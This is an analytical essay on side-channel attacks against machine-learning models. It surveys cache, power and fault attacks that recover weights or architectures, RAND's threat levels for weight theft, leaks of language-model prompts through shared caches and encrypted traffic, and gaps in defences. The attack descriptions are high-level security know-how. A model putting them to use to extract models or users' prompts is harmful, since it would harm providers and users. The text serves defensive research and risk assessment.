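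In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues compare query attacks by the accuracy of the copy, the number of queries and, where possible, the queries per weight. For side-channel attacks, they record only whether each one fully or partly achieved its goal, and they warn that performance depends strongly on the device. They complain that many query papers leave out the numbers needed for a fair comparison. Poor reporting is therefore a problem in both kinds of research, but better reporting alone would not remove the differences that hardware causes between side-channel results.

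Results can also go out of date when the software changes. Cache Telepathy counted calls to a standard mathematics library, but some companies use a compiler to turn a finished model into a separate program. Mohammadi and colleagues say this weakens the older cache attacks. DeepCache, published in 2024, found that the compiled programs also have regular patterns. It cuts a recording of cache activity into layers, turns each piece into a list of numbers and looks up the closest match in a database of known layers. The researchers had to develop this new method to recover the kind of information that Cache Telepathy got from library calls.

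Chip makers also release new designs faster than researchers can test them. Mohammadi and colleagues mention tensor cores, chips modelled on the brain and processors that compute with light. A team that spends a year studying one chip may find that customers have moved to the next one. This explanation is better supported than the price of equipment because it accounts for both the cost of starting and the small number of follow-up studies.

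### What the attacks recover

Twelve of the 19 side-channel works in the 2023 survey tried to recover weights or other learned parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues credit only three of the twelve with complete success. One copied decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. Another caused faults in a network that its owner had adapted from a public model, so only the last few layers were secret. The third read data as it passed unencrypted between a computer's main processor and its GPU, which is closer to eavesdropping than to inferring weights from a by-product.

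The situation had improved only a little by late 2026, when Qaiss and colleagues still described exact recovery of a whole network under realistic conditions as an open problem.

Researchers will work on a hard problem if partial progress is useful. They have published thousands of papers on making image classifiers more robust, and although no classifier is yet as robust as a person, a small improvement is publishable and others can build on it. Partial results from side channels look less impressive, even when they demonstrate a real leak, because an attacker who recovers 300 of a model's five million weights still has no working model.

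Side-channel attackers can recover a model's architecture more easily than its weights, but many companies use published designs, which leaves little to steal. RAND, a US research organisation, adds in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that even a secret architecture is harder to protect than weights. It is a small amount of information, many employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorise it. A thief therefore has simpler ways to get it than measuring a processor.

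At the leading companies, however, a new design can be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an annual gain of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

from better methods, including better architectures. A rival who learned a year's worth of unpublished improvements could train a comparable model with about a third of the computing power. Public architectures therefore help to explain why few people worry about thieves copying an ordinary image classifier, but the argument is much weaker for a company with its own unpublished design.

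### What attackers have done

There appear to be no publicly known side-channel attacks on models outside research. Mohammadi and colleagues want to show that the danger is more than theoretical, but their example is the suspicion that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, which they acknowledge nobody has confirmed. DeepSeek was suspected of copying the models by using them, not by measuring the computers that run them.

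Known attackers have mostly used easier methods. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 used ordinary queries, and the break-ins at two private-inference services that November did not require a side channel either. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nobody has publicly blamed a side channel for either leak.

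The public record of attacks is incomplete, probably most of all for side channels. RAND notes that skilled intruders often remain undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-funded states that they knew of had never become public. A thief who only listens also leaves less evidence than one who logs in, sends queries or copies files. The lack of known cases suggests that side channels are not a common criminal method, but it is weak evidence about what intelligence agencies do.

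### RAND's assessment

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is side channels, which RAND grouped with wiretaps and ways of reaching computers with no network connection. RAND chose what to include mainly by looking for evidence that attackers had used a method against real computer systems of any kind, so the inclusion of side channels doesn't mean that anyone has used one against a model.

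RAND scores each of the 38 methods from 1 to 5 for each of five levels of attacker, rather than ranking them in a single order. The score reflects how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to stealing the weights, even if other steps must follow.

The scores are rough averages, and RAND names side channels as one of two methods on which expert opinions varied especially widely. The other was large-scale access to zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the manufacturer. Experts agreed much more about ordinary digital break-ins. RAND found varied opinions on methods that academics rarely study or that only a few attackers use. Limited research may therefore be one reason nobody can say with confidence whether side channels deserve more study.

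The target may also differ from the one in most machine-learning papers. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of the report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes side channels as a way to steal the key that gives access to the weights. The key is a much easier target than the weights because it is far smaller. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and a 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than one terabyte. A thief with the key could copy every weight exactly without analysing any of the model's layers. For a company's security staff, research on cryptographic side channels may therefore be at least as relevant as research on neural networks.

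Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the work to unpublished research ideas, or "algorithmic insights". They consulted 20 experts in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten separately, and followed up with interviews. Their list of 44 methods still includes side channels and uses the same five levels of attacker.

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
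| 2 | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten people for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The experts worried most about people, including employees who take bribes or reveal too much in conversation. They considered several methods feasible even at the lowest level, an amateur with a $1,000 budget. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. The amateur could also afford the $3 sensor, but would have to get it next to the right cable and know how to interpret the signal. A panel of 20 experts cannot measure how often each kind of attack happens, but known attacks are consistent with its main concern.

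### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many people in the industry assume general security measures will deal with side channels. After BarraCUDA, for example, NVIDIA advised preventing physical access. AISI Japan likewise starts with conventional protections and adds measures specific to AI.

For most companies this is a sensible order of work. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of getting in with a stolen password and, independently, a 5% chance of succeeding through a side channel. The chance that at least one works is

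1 − (0.5 × 0.95) = 52.5%

Closing the side channel lowers the risk of a successful attack to 50%, while securing the passwords lowers it to 5%. Once the passwords are secure, the side channel is the only risk left. It matters more as the rest of the system improves, because a determined attacker will look for any weakness that remains.

RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. A company that still has exposed passwords would gain little from first building a room that blocks stray signals. In the 2026 framework, such rooms belong to the top two of five security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures at those levels to change how an organisation works and perhaps to require government help.

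The assumption fails when the defender does not control the place where the signal escapes, as with a smart camera that a customer has taken home. Passwords and building security do not prevent side-channel attacks on a device in the attacker's possession. Mohammadi and colleagues note that drones, vehicles and household devices often have little protection against tampering and little spare computing power for defences.

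### The case for more research

Language-model services have weakened the old argument that side-channel attacks require access that is hard to get, because attacks on encrypted traffic and shared prompt caches need neither a probe nor a program on the provider's machine. These attacks also threaten users rather than the provider. RAND's two reports are about the theft of weights and research ideas, so their priorities are little help in deciding how much effort to put into keeping prompts private.

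Research on side channels seems to be growing, and the Japanese institute's list is consistent with this but too short to prove it. Nine of the ten side-channel works on the list date from 2024 or 2025, compared with 60% of the works on other attacks. If side-channel works were no more recent than the rest, nine or more out of ten would fall in those years only about 5% of the time. But all four fault attacks date from those years. Of the other six works, five do, and five or more would do so by chance about 23% of the time. The institute also dates BarraCUDA to 2025, when it appeared at a conference, although the team first released it in 2023.

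The subjects have changed more clearly than the numbers. Three of the six works attack language models or mixture-of-experts models, while most of the targets in the 2023 survey were image classifiers. Mohammadi and colleagues still describe transformers as largely unexplored, but their references include three attacks from 2025 on transformers or language models. They are more convincing when they say that few studies cover federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, or attacks that combine several signals, such as timing, power and cache activity.

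Defences have received even less attention. Most defences in Oliynyk and colleagues' list monitor queries, alter the model's inputs or answers, or mark the model so that its owner can recognise a copy. An attacker who measures the hardware may avoid the first two kinds. Marking could still help identify a stolen copy, but Mohammadi and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tested whether marks survive theft through a side channel. Some programs watch a computer for signs of a cache attack, but their designers have mostly tested them on encryption software.

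It is reasonable to study side channels less than evasion, since anyone who can send a model an input can attempt evasion, and no criminal use of side channels against models is known. A 25-fold difference is harder to justify. Another attack on a standard image classifier adds little to 10,000 earlier papers, while a careful test of a widely used chip may be the first of its kind. Hardware also takes years to design and replace, so if researchers wait for a publicly known theft before they study a chip, its owners may have to use it for years without the masking or shuffling that its designers could have built in.
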